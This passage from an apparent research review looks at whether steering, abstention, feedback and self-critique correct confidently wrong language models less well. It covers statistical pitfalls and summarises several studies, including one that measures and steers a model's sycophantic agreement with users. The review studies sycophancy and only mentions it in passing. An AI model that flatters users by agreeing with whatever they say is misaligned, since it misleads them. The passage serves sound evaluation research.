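The problem is most direct when researchers use the same baseline score both as the moderator and to calculate the change. Suppose a model's true starting rate is r and the luck in its baseline score is e. The measured starting point is r + e, and the measured change is the later score minus (r + e). If a higher rate is worse, a positive e makes the model look worse at the start and its improvement look larger. An unlucky run of wrong answers at baseline affects the overconfidence gap in the same way, because it lowers accuracy and widens the gap.

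If true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and luck adds one of 5, then a model that measures 10 points higher at the start will appear to improve by an extra 2 points:

10 × 5² / (10² + 5²) = 2

That is enough to cancel out a real effect. If models truly improved by 2.5 points less for every 10-point increase in starting rate, the data would show no relationship.

Measuring the moderator on separate questions solves most of this problem, because the luck in the moderator is then unrelated to the luck in the change. Noise in the moderator still makes a real relationship look weaker, by a fifth in this example, and the only way to fix that is to measure the moderator with more questions.

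Within one model, regression to the mean can work in the other direction. Suppose researchers collect the questions a model got wrong, apply an intervention, and count how many answers become right. In the earlier two-choice example, answering again with no intervention would fix 5% of the confident errors and 40% of the hesitant ones. If researchers credit those corrections to the intervention, it will seem to work far better on hesitant errors, and the within-model claim will appear true even if the intervention did nothing. (Counting only corrected errors also misses the right answers that became wrong.) To account for regression to the mean, researchers can ask the same questions again without the intervention and subtract the share of errors that are corrected anyway.

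### Limited headroom and the choice of scale

A score can't move past the end of its scale. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) gave four leading models from late 2025 an impossible task and had them rate how aversive it was, from 1 to 7. They could use a tool that was described as bringing relief but didn't make the task possible. After using it, GPT-5.1 lowered its rating by 0.38 points on average, and the other three lowered theirs by 1.38 to 1.52.

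Szeider attributes GPT-5.1's smaller change to its low starting point. Its average rating before using the tool was 2.08, compared with 4.00 to 4.66 for the other models, so it could fall by at most 1.08 points. As a share of the largest possible drop, its rating fell by 35% and the others' fell by somewhere between 38% and 51%, so most of the apparent difference between the models disappears when the change is measured this way.

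Differences in headroom can similarly hide a real tendency for interventions to work least on the most confidently wrong models. A model with a confident-error rate of 5% can't improve by more than 5 points, while a model at 60% has much more room, so the worst models can seem to gain most. Headroom can also make this tendency appear when it isn't real, as in the steering example, where an equal push in log-odds moved the confident error fewer percentage points than the hesitant one.

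The result can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose an intervention lowers the log-odds of a confident error by 1 in two models with starting rates of 60% and 10%. Their rates fall to about 36% and 4%, so the effect is equal in log-odds but larger in percentage points for the first model.

| Scale | Model starting at 60% | Model starting at 10% | Larger apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
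| Percentage points | Falls by 24 | Falls by 6 | Model starting at 60% |
| Share of confident errors removed | 41% | 61% | Model starting at 10% |
| Log-odds | Falls by 1 | Falls by 1 | Neither |

All of these scales are valid. Percentage points best show how many fewer errors users will see, and log-odds are closer to what the theory of steering predicts. But researchers who pick the scale after seeing the data can find support for or against the claim in the same experiment.

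### Measuring overconfidence too late

Some studies report confidence only after the intervention. Suppose two models both start with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap of 10 points. A debate raises one model's accuracy to 75% and lowers the other's to 60%, while their confidence stays at 80%. Their gaps are now 5 and 20 points. The debate caused this difference, since the models were equally overconfident when it began, but someone who saw only the final figures would see only that the more overconfident model did worse.

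To test whether an effect depends on starting confidence, researchers need to measure the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy before the intervention, or in a copy of the model that never received it. If they measure the gap afterwards, any model that the intervention made less accurate will look more overconfident unless its confidence also fell. Interventions can then appear to work least on the most overconfident models even if starting confidence made no difference, and collecting more data won't correct the error.

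### Moderators that stand in for something else

Even a well-measured moderator may not be why effects differ. *From Tokens to Policy* (Cadei, Otchere and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an anti-poverty programme that works better near markets. Places with markets also tend to have more roads, so road density would predict where the programme works. Building a road to a place without a market wouldn't make the programme work there.

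An overconfidence gap could predict which models benefit from self-critique without being the cause. For example, small models may tend to be both more overconfident and worse at using criticism. If so, making a small model less confident wouldn't help it benefit from self-critique.

Larger studies don't remove this problem. Cadei and colleagues show that as an experiment gains power, a method that tests traits one at a time finds more and more of these stand-ins, because each one does predict the effect. Comparing models of the same size would control for size, but unmeasured causes may remain. The most direct check is to change a model's confidence and see whether its response to the intervention also changes.

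A stand-in can still be useful if the aim is only to predict which models an intervention will fail to help. In that case, it doesn't matter why the gap predicts failure, as long as it also predicts failure in new models.

### Telling non-responders from noise

In almost any experiment, some models will show no improvement, and this can happen even when the true effect is the same for every model. Suppose an intervention lowers the true confident-error rate of all 20 models from 40% to 30%, and researchers test each model on 100 questions before and after. Each measured effect has a standard error of about 7 points, so the results will typically range from a fall of more than 20 points to a slight rise, and one or two models will appear not to improve.

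A wide spread of effects is therefore weak evidence that non-responders exist. Athey and Wager make the same point about causal forests, whose estimated effects always vary, whether or not they are more accurate than the plain average. Noise in tests of language models can also be large. According to *evalci*, when one model is tested twice, its two results can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

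Repeating the experiment separates true differences from noise. The variance of the measured effects is the variance of the true effects plus the variance of the noise. True differences should show up again in a second run, while noise should not. The expected correlation between the effects in the two runs is:

true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

In the earlier example of 20 models, the true effects are −20 points for 14 models and zero for six, which gives a variance of 84. With 100 questions before and after, noise adds about 35 to the variance of the measured effects. The measured effects in two runs should therefore correlate at about 84/119, or 0.7. If every model had truly responded equally, the correlation would be close to zero.

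The second run should use new questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates noise in a model's answers from noise in the choice of questions. Repeating the same questions reveals only the noise in the answers. If both runs used the same questions, a model could fail to improve both times because the intervention suited those questions poorly, and then improve on a different set.

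Researchers also need good estimates of the noise, because if they subtract too little, they will overestimate how much models differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Showing that a particular model is a non-responder is harder, because no experiment can distinguish an effect of zero from a very small one. Researchers commonly handle this by setting equivalence bounds in advance, which define the range of effects small enough to treat as zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also uses this method.

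Suppose the range is 2 points in either direction. For one of the six models that stayed at 60%, the usual 90% confidence interval would need about 3,200 questions in each condition to fit inside this range, even if the measured effect were exactly zero. This assumes all the answers are independent, and pairing could reduce the number. With 100 questions in each condition, the interval would extend about 11 points each way, so the test couldn't distinguish between a model that doesn't respond and one whose confident errors fall by 10 points.

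### What an adequate test would look like

A test of the across-model reading could go like this:

1. Choose the measure of confidence, the outcome and the scale, and publish the choices before collecting any data.
2. Recruit many models from different developers and give them all the same questions.
3. Measure each model's overconfidence gap on one set of questions, before the intervention.
4. On a separate set, run every model several times with the intervention and several times without it.
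5. Estimate how the effect changes with the gap, using a multilevel model that gives each AI model its own effect.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new questions.

Testing enough models is the hardest requirement to meet. Researchers need 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the gap and the effect at the usual 5% significance level, and 85 models for a correlation of 0.3. These figures assume that the models are independent, but versions of one model often share training data and methods. Forty models from four developers would therefore provide less information than 40 unrelated ones, so the analysis should group models from the same family.

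Choosing the analysis in advance matters because there are many options. The results for Llama 3 70B on physics questions show how much the measure of confidence alone can matter. Three ways to measure confidence, three scales and two outcomes already give 18 possible analyses, and even a few comparisons can produce a false positive. In simulations of four equally good models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found a 19% chance that at least one of the six pairs would appear to differ.

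Naming possible moderators in advance can help detect a difference that a broad search misses. For the school data, researchers had named two school traits beforehand. The broad search found nothing significant, but a direct test of these two traits found a clear difference for one (p = 0.003) and not for the other (p = 0.30). Athey and Wager say that even the smaller p-value wouldn't survive a strict correction for multiple tests, but they take it seriously because it concerned one of only two hypotheses set in advance.

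It would also help to run the whole analysis on a comparison with no true effect, such as two batches of answers from the same unaltered model. If overconfident models still seem to respond less, the pattern comes from the method.

The within-model reading takes far fewer resources to test, because one model may be enough if it makes plenty of errors at every level of confidence. Researchers should estimate the confidence of each answer from one batch of samples and the intervention's effect from another, and compare the intervention with simply asking the question again. The result would apply only to that model until someone repeated the test on others.

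Harmful behaviour needs a separate test because readily complying with a request isn't the same as being sure of a false answer. The starting measure could be how often a model complies with a dangerous request across repeated attempts, and the outcome how often it complies after the intervention.

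## Steering and abstention tested on confident errors

If steering shifts the log-odds of every answer equally, an error held with 95% confidence needs about seven times as large a shift as one held with 60%. A rule that withholds low-confidence answers will miss the confident error altogether. Few experiments have checked these predictions on real errors. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) came closest, testing steering, abstention and prompting on small open models. However, it sorted errors by confidence only in the abstention and prompting tests, and in the steering tests it sorted them by whether the model knew the answer.

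### Whether the model knows the answer

A model can get a question wrong because it never learned the answer, or because it learned the answer and failed to produce it. It can make either kind of error with high or low certainty, so Simhi and colleagues distinguish four types:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model doesn't know the answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

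To find out which questions a model could reliably answer, the researchers gave it each one six times, with three solved examples in the prompt. They took the model's most probable answer once and sampled the other five at random. They counted a question as known if all six answers matched the reference answer and as unknown if none did, and set aside the 3% to 5% in between. For each of the three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B), about two-thirds of the questions in TriviaQA counted as known, compared with about a third in Natural Questions, a harder set.

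They then asked the models the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts asked for accuracy, some imitated a nervous or chatty user, and one contained deliberate typos. The models now got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

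Here, a slip is a wrong answer to a question the model can otherwise answer correctly, and an error from ignorance is a wrong answer to one it can't. Simhi and colleagues provoked the slips in their study, which they call a main limitation because errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

### What steering fixed

Simhi and colleagues built a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations on wrong answers from its average activations on right ones. They added it to 48 attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. On TriviaQA, steering fixed 13% to 21% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and prompt, but only 5% to 7% of errors from ignorance. They take this as evidence that they sorted the errors correctly, since steering adds no facts and can only help a model use what it already knows.

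The results below are for the prompts most like ordinary use. The last two columns show the estimated effects of steering the model on 1,000 questions it can answer correctly.

| Model and questions | Slips fixed | Errors from ignorance fixed | Slips fixed per 1,000 known questions | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 21% | 5% | 8 | 11 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 16% | 5% | 8 | 29 |
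| Mistral, TriviaQA | 19% | 6% | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 13% | 4% | 9 | 39 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 19% | 5% | 20 | 60 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 23% | 5% | 21 | 37 |

Steering every known question would have spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones in all six cases, because right answers are so much more common. On TriviaQA, for example, Llama got about 52 of every 1,000 known questions wrong. Steering fixed 16% of those, or 8, but spoiled 3% of the 948 right answers, or 29. Simhi and colleagues describe the effect on right answers as minimal, and it is small as a percentage.

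The difference between slips and errors from ignorance is large and appears in every model, but the model's knowledge may not fully explain it. Simhi and colleagues built one vector from slips and another from errors from ignorance, so the steering differed between the two groups. Slips may also be easier to reverse. The model had answered each of these questions correctly six times before a change in the prompt changed its answer, so almost any further disturbance might change it back. Steering with a random vector would have tested this, but Simhi and colleagues don't report doing so.

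The comparison also can't show whether confidence matters. Simhi and colleagues didn't divide the errors in the steering test by certainty, and they never measured certainty for errors from ignorance. If most of a model's confident errors were falsehoods it absorbed in training, steering would do little to correct them, but the cause would be the model's ignorance rather than its confidence. A much better test of the within-model reading would divide the slips into confident and hesitant ones and steer both groups with the same vector.

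Stronger steering might help with confident errors, but in a small trial on Llama it also damaged more right answers. Doubling the strength on the attention heads raised the share of slips fixed from 13% to 29% but lowered the share of right answers preserved from 98% to 90%. Doubling it on the feed-forward layers, another part of the network, lowered the share of slips fixed from 32% to 13% and the share of right answers preserved from 85% to 30%. If a confident error really needs seven times the steering strength, the model may stop working properly before the error changes.

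These results are even weaker evidence about differences between models. Gemma responded best of the three to steering on TriviaQA and worst on Natural Questions, so a model's response may depend heavily on the questions.

### What counts as certain

In the second half of the study, Simhi and colleagues measured certainty, but only for slips. They used the same three models, their instruction-tuned versions (which have had further training to follow requests, as chatbots do) and a larger Gemma model. They measured certainty in three ways:

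- The probability of the first token of the answer.
- The difference between that probability and the runner-up's.
- Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups them by meaning. It is low when most of the answers mean the same thing.

They then needed a cut-off between certain and uncertain answers. For each measure they chose the value t that makes this total as small as possible:

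(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

They calculated the cut-off on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Slips are rare, so with the natural proportions the total would depend almost entirely on the right answers. The best cut-off would then be low, and more slips would count as certain. Equal numbers make the cut-off stricter, which is the cautious choice when trying to show that confident slips exist.

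By this standard, the models were certain in 9% to 43% of their slips, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Confident slips were rare compared with right answers. Mistral slipped on about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it knew, and was certain in about 18% of those slips by first-token probability. That is roughly 9 confident slips per 1,000 known questions.

"Certain" can mean something fairly weak here, because the cut-off is relative to each model. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used the same rule and reported a cut-off of 0.5 for Mistral in one setting. Its examples of high-certainty errors range from a Gemma answer with a first-token probability of 0.31 to a Mistral-Instruct answer at 0.99, which named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book. In the Gemma example, the sampled answers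 all meant the same thing (a semantic entropy of zero), so the model may have split its probability between different wordings. Even so, many of these errors could be much less confident than the 95% error in the earlier predictions.

The instruction-tuned models were more certain in their slips. About 20% of Mistral's slips had a probability of at least 50%, while about 20% of Mistral-Instruct's had a probability of at least 90%. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma was about as certain in its slips as the 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly more so.

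Which model has the larger share of confident errors depends on how certainty is measured. On TriviaQA, first-token probability classed 27% of Llama-Instruct's slips and 22% of Mistral-Instruct's as certain, while semantic entropy classed 15% and 23%, respectively. A test of whether interventions work least on the most confidently wrong models could therefore give opposite answers for these two models, depending on the measure used.

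Confident slips also tended to recur when the prompt changed. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident slips a model made under two prompts and measured their overlap, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. On Natural Questions, the average overlap was between 13% and 41%, depending on the model and measure. For random sets of slips of the same size, it was between 4% and 14%. So the confident slips weren't just random noise.

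### Which methods catch confident slips

To see whether existing methods work on these errors, Simhi and colleagues introduced the CM-Score (CM stands for certainty misalignment). It is the share of confident slips that a method deals with:

CM-Score = (confident slips the method deals with) / (all confident slips)

A score of 1 means that the method dealt with every confident error. The strict version counts an error as confident only if all three certainty measures agree, while the flexible version needs just one. For abstention rules and probes, dealing with an error means withholding the wrong answer, not correcting it.

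They compared three kinds of method:

- **Prompting.** One prompt asked the model to reflect on its answer. The other, called null-shot prompting, tells a model to consult examples that don't exist.
- **Certainty-based abstention.** One rule withheld an answer when the model's repeated samples varied a lot, and another when the samples had low average probability.
- **Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Simhi and colleagues trained it to tell right answers from slips, then withheld the answers it flagged.

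The probe did best on confident slips, followed by certainty-based abstention and then prompting. Prompting and abstention did much better on some of the usual measures, such as overall accuracy or accuracy on all slips, than on the CM-Score. The probe's score was only slightly lower on confident slips than on slips in general. Simhi and colleagues also trained a probe on data in which 65% of the examples were confident slips, and it beat the other methods by 1 to 5 percentage points.

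Abstention was almost bound to do poorly, because the rules act only when the model is uncertain, and it was certain on these slips. The rules could have caught some of them, because their certainty measures differed from those used to select the slips, but the measures are closely related. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports a similar test on six models, and in every model, each certainty-based rule missed a substantial share of the high-certainty errors. The useful finding is that switching to a different certainty measure didn't solve the problem.

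Prompting is more informative because the method doesn't require it to fail on confident slips. A prompt that asks for reflection could in principle make a model reconsider an answer it gave with 99% probability. It rarely seems to have done so, which supports the within-model reading. But part of the difference may not come from reflection. Confident slips are more likely than hesitant ones to persist when the prompt changes, so adding an irrelevant sentence might also have removed more of the hesitant slips. Simhi and colleagues don't report that comparison.

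The evidence for ranking prompting below abstention is also weaker than it looks. Prompting was tested only on the three instruction-tuned models, while the other methods were tested on all six. Instruction-tuned models tend to be more confident when they are wrong, so the test of prompting may have been harder.

The probe is the best evidence that some methods can work on confident errors. A model's output can look certain while its activations still contain signs that the answer is wrong, and a simple classifier can learn to detect them. The published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also reports that a probe beat existing methods on these errors. But the probe needs labelled examples of the model's own slips, and it hasn't been shown to work on confident errors from ignorance. A model that has learned a falsehood may have no internal sign of the error.

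Steering also works on activations, so it might share the probe's advantage. But Simhi and colleagues didn't calculate a CM-Score for steering, so *HACK* doesn't show whether steering is worse at fixing confident errors than hesitant ones.

It also cannot show whether models with more confident slips respond less, because both the main results and the appendix give CM-Scores only as averages over models. Separate scores for each model would help, but there are only six models, from three families, and detecting even a fairly strong correlation would take 29.

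### Steering and firmly held positions

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests more directly whether steering depends on the starting point, although it studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says, rather than factual errors. Buchan tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 25 topics. For each topic, the user stated one opinion in some trials ("Cats are better pets than dogs") and the opposite opinion in others, then asked whether the model agreed.

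Testing whether a model agrees with both a claim and its reverse separates sycophancy from a real preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time with the reverse, which suggests a real preference. Buchan classed seven topics as sycophantic because the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time.

Buchan then made a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations before it agreed from those before it disagreed. Before steering, the model agreed with 93% of statements on sycophantic topics and 96% of true statements such as "The Earth is round". Steering reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, to about 10%, but reduced agreement with true statements by only 14%. The starting rates were almost the same, so Buchan concludes that more room to fall can't explain the larger drop in sycophantic agreement.

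(The 96% appears to leave out one factual topic. The model agreed only 55% of the time that humans and dinosaurs didn't live at the same time. Across all the factual topics, agreement with the true side fell by 20%.)

A random vector produced a difference of only 7 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 75 for the real vector, so disturbing the model isn't enough to explain the result. The real vector's direction doesn't seem to explain it either, because the vector overlapped about equally with the model's activations for sycophantic and factual agreement, even though those lay in largely different regions.

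But similar rates of agreement don't necessarily mean similar confidence. Buchan ran 20 trials per statement, and on three of the factual topics the model agreed with the true side every time. A result of 20 out of 20 is compatible with any underlying rate above about 86%, so it can't distinguish a model that would agree 97% of the time from one that would agree 99.99% of the time, even though the two are very far apart in log-odds.

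An equal push on the factual and other statements could have produced much the same result. A fall from 93% to 10% is a drop of about 4.8 in log-odds. If the model would normally agree that the Earth is round 99.9% of the time, the same drop would leave it at 89%. Steering may have changed the factual answers less because the model was more confident in them, as the simple theory of steering predicts, or because it processes facts differently. Recording the probability of "yes" before steering would help separate these explanations.

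Buchan did find a measure that predicted the effect, which was the lower of the model's two agreement rates on each topic. It is high if the model agrees with both sides and low if it firmly rejects one. On the original 25 topics, it correlated at 0.88 with the size of the steering effect. Buchan then used it to predict the effect on 12 new topics, and the predictions correlated at 0.84 with the results. The one clear exception was zoos. The model often agreed both that zoos are unethical and that they are ethical, so the formula predicted that agreement would fall by 72%, but it fell by only 24%.

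Predicting new topics in advance is a good test, and few studies of steering include one. But differences in how far agreement could fall may explain part of the correlation. If the model agrees that the Earth is round 100% of the time and that it is flat 0% of the time, its average agreement is 50% and can't fall by more than 50 points. On cats and dogs, agreement started at 100% and 95%, so the average could fall by almost 98 points. If Buchan's effect for each topic combines both sides, topics with a low score had less room to change.

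The prompt also mattered. The main experiment's prompt told the model to act as a friend having a casual chat. Switching to a neutral prompt, without any steering, cut its agreement on three sycophantic topics from 93% to 5%. Buchan then steered at half the earlier strength and measured agreement with three true statements that the model had accepted every time under each prompt. Agreement fell by 3 percentage points with the friendly prompt, 7 with one that asked for an expert's assessment and 30 with the neutral one. Either the model held these facts less firmly under the neutral prompt, which wouldn't show when agreement was 100% under every prompt, or something other than firmness affects how well steering works.

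None of these results involved a confident factual error. The model agreed with the false side of the factual topics less than 6% of the time, so there was almost nothing to correct. The answers that resisted steering mostly agreed with true statements, and that resistance is useful. A vector strong enough to overturn firmly held falsehoods could also overturn firmly held truths. Buchan also had little room to steer harder, because doubling the strength again reduced the share of usable responses to below 68%.

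Buchan also tried the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mistral was about as sycophantic as Llama at the start, but steering reduced its agreement only from 96% to 85%. The starting rates don't explain why steering worked less well on Mistral, and two models are too few to identify the cause.

### Why steering can have the opposite effect

Steering can also fail when a model has low confidence in its answer. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked in the wrong direction on about a third of questions, and they looked for the cause in the examples used to build the steering vector.

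Each example has a question and two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The difference between the model's activations for the two answers gives a direction, and the steering vector is the average of these directions. Steering had larger effects and backfired less often when the directions were similar. It also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. If the directions vary widely, their average may not represent the behaviour well, so adding it can move the model's answers to some questions away from the behaviour.

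Braun and colleagues tried seven types of prompts for building the steering vector. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but on average they worked about equally well.

These findings help explain why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. They don't identify the questions within a set where steering will have little effect, which a test of the within-model reading would need to do. The sets also provide little evidence about harmful actions, because the model only chooses between two answers about what it would say or do, even in the sets that concern dangerous behaviour such as manipulating people to achieve a goal.

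Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends this work and argues that one fixed direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour. It also raises a possibility much closer to the claim about confidence: steering has to be strong enough to overcome what the model already favours, and the strength needed may vary a lot between questions. If so, a single strength would be too weak for some questions and too strong for others.

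However, both studies look for predictors in the geometry of the activations, not in starting confidence. Testing starting confidence would be fairly easy with their data, which include the log-odds between the two answers to every question, with and without steering. Plotting the change in log-odds against the starting value would show whether steering moves confident answers less. Because the log-odds come directly from the model and not from repeated samples, lucky or unlucky answers wouldn't distort the result through regression to the mean.

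The thesis also describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B on the same kinds of questions. The same behaviours tended to be easy to steer in both models, which suggests that steering depends more on the behaviour than on the model. If that holds for other models, differences in their overconfidence may explain little about how well steering works. Tan and colleagues also traced part of steering's unreliability to the models' preference for particular answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", whatever the question. This preference can make a model look confident in an answer when it only favours the label.

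## Feedback, self-critique and debate tested on confident errors

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest evidence against the claim that confident errors are the hardest to fix. It tested whether these errors persist more than others even when the feedback is very good. Models retried questions they had got wrong, with feedback from another model that could see the right answer. Many errors remained, but the confident ones seemed no more likely to remain than the others.

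### Feedback from a model that can see the answer

The five models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. They answered questions from nine sets, including competition mathematics, trivia and graduate-level science. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the right answer (and a worked solution, if there was one) and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. A filter masked the answer if the feedback contained it. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its prompt.

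Detailed feedback helped a lot. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Maverick reached 73.3%, which was 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below its target, the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. Even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the target on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

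Jiang and colleagues then had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, classify the errors that Claude still made at the end. Depending on the questions and the version of Claude, 63% to 100% were cases in which Claude hadn't followed good feedback. An example from Scout shows what this can look like. The question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and Scout chose wheat. The feedback hinted that the answer was a different crop, but Scout chose wheat again and gave much the same reasons. (Wheat is a defensible answer, so some of the apparent resistance may come from doubtful answer keys.)

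Jiang and colleagues tested whether overconfidence was the cause, using the average probability of the tokens in a model's first response as its confidence. They gave Scout and Maverick 450 multiplications of two five-digit numbers, a task with no subject matter that could affect the results. They report no significant correlation between confidence and either final accuracy or the size of the improvement, and conclude that overconfidence doesn't explain the resistance. They don't report the correlation's size.

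The measure of confidence is weak because it averages over the tokens in the models' written working. Most tokens in a written multiplication are copied digits and stock phrases, which a model predicts with near certainty, so the average can be high even if the model was unsure of the one digit it got wrong. Noise of this kind in a moderator makes a real relationship look weaker.

The test was also too small to detect a modest effect. Scout got only 2.2% of the multiplications right at first, but feedback then fixed most of its errors, leaving few to compare. The paper's counts of the failures that models shared imply that the three Llama models together finished with about 165 wrong answers out of 1,350, or 12%. If about 12% of one model's errors survive and researchers compare the more confident half of its errors with the less confident half, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting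 a difference if 17% of the confident errors survived and 8% of the others. If the true figures were 15% and 10%, they would miss the difference almost two times in three.

Jiang and colleagues also plotted Scout's improvement against its confidence on four other sets of questions. On GPQA, the gains were largest at moderate confidence and shrank at high confidence. On MMLU and MMLU Pro, two sets of exam questions, the less confident answers improved somewhat more. On TriviaQA there was no clear pattern.

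Three of the four sets therefore give some support to the claim, but this could be because Scout's confident answers were more often right to begin with and so had less room to improve. Jiang and colleagues suggest this explanation for the two sets of exam questions. They measured the gain in accuracy over all questions at each confidence level, but the share of errors fixed at each level would be a much better measure.

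Agreement among repeated samples might predict resistance to feedback where average token probability didn't. Jiang and colleagues noticed that on multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options, even after learning that those were wrong. Such a model is confident in the sense that its samples agree, whatever its average token probability. When the researchers drew 25 answers at each attempt and discarded any that the model had already tried, accuracy rose but still fell short of the target, so repetition was part of the problem.

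*Feedback Friction* is fairly good evidence against a very large effect of confidence on one arithmetic task, but it doesn't rule out overconfidence as a cause of resistance to feedback in general.

### People who are told the right answer

People are often better at correcting their confident errors than their hesitant ones, if someone tells them the right answer. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. It surprised them because they expected firmly held beliefs to be harder to replace.

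Butler and colleagues (2011), in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, asked people general-knowledge questions about science. After each answer, people rated their confidence and then saw the correct answer. Half answered the same questions again immediately, and the other half a week later. Both groups corrected high-confidence errors more often than low-confidence ones.

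But the group that waited a week corrected fewer errors overall, and confident errors were more likely than hesitant ones to return in the same form. It seems that the feedback hadn't erased the old answers, and people fell back on them when they forgot the new ones.

The usual explanation is surprise. People who were sure of an answer pay more attention when they learn that it was wrong, and so they remember the correction better. But *Memory and truth* describes an experiment that complicates this. Some people had given a right answer with high confidence and then received false feedback. That should have been just as surprising, yet they showed no hypercorrection towards the false answer. This suggests that people partly recognise the truth when they see it. (In the same experiment, the ordinary hypercorrection effect was no longer significant when people took another test after a short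 delay.)

Knowledge may explain part of the effect. In *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018), students in an introductory horticulture course who knew more about the subject tended to be more confident in their errors and better at correcting them. High confidence could therefore be a sign of prior knowledge, which gives students more to connect a correction to.

Trick questions are an exception. In two experiments with multiple-choice questions, people corrected their hesitant errors on trick questions as often as their confident ones. Remembering the feedback and their original answer predicted whether they corrected an error, but confidence and surprise did not. People may think hard about a trick question before they get it wrong, and that effort could help them remember the answer afterwards.

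These experiments don't contradict the claim about language models as directly as they seem to, because people only had to remember an answer that someone had given them. Most interventions on models provide much less:

| What the feedback reveals | Example | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Are you sure?" | Notice the error and find the right answer |
| That the answer is wrong | The simplest feedback in *Feedback Friction* | Find the right answer |
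| Where the mistake is | The detailed feedback in *Feedback Friction* | Work out the right answer from the hints |
| The right answer | The hypercorrection experiments | Remember it |

High confidence is most likely to be an obstacle when the feedback adds no information, because the model has to treat its own answer as possibly wrong before it can improve it. When the feedback includes the right answer, high confidence can help, much as supervised training in theory makes larger updates on confident errors. The hypercorrection effect is therefore a reason to expect models to correct confident errors when given the right answer, but it is weak evidence about self-critique, which doesn't supply that answer.

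### Asking a model to check its own answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the most direct test of self-critique on confident errors. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and give a confidence rating for each answer. They then showed the model its own answer, asked whether that answer was correct, and asked for a second one. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

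The model said that 98% of its right answers were correct, but it said the same of 68% of its wrong ones. Whether it noticed an error made a large difference to what happened next:

| | Errors it noticed | Errors it endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors | 32% | 68% |
| Changed the answer | 97% | 27% |
| New answer right, if changed | About a third | About a third |
| Error fixed in the end | About 30% | About 9% |

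The model's stated confidence was a good predictor of which errors it would detect. Between an error it detected and one it endorsed, the detected error had the lower stated confidence about 74% of the time (chance is 50%). But once the model had changed a wrong answer, its stated confidence barely predicted whether the new answer would be right (52%). High confidence therefore seems to block self-critique at the detection step, and doesn't mean that the model lacks a better answer.

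This supports the within-model reading. Because the model always gave its most probable answer, random variation between samples couldn't have produced the corrections, so regression to the mean is less of a worry than in most studies of self-critique.

However, the result depends on how one measures confidence. The probability of the answer's tokens was no better than chance (48%) at predicting which errors the model would notice. This counts against the theory that an error made with 95% probability is harder to fix than one made with 60%, at least for the step of noticing the error.

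The link with stated confidence is also less informative than it looks, because it may partly show that the model rates its own answers consistently. "How confident are you in this answer?" and "Is this answer correct?" are nearly the same question, so a model that gives a high number in reply to the first will tend to say yes to the second.

The model's activations contained more information than either measure. Kumaran and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. Given one noticed error and one endorsed error, such a classifier could tell which was which 96% of the time. It could also weakly predict (61%) which changed answers would be right. Simhi and colleagues likewise found that a probe could detect confident slips that other methods missed. Both results suggest that it might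 be possible to use activations instead of stated confidence to decide when a model should reconsider.

The main findings also held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither model is a recent one trained to reason at length, and models that are may catch more errors before answering.

### How much room the model has to reconsider

A model may also fail to correct itself because it has no room to think. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Because this challenge never varied, it gave the model no information about whether its answer was correct.

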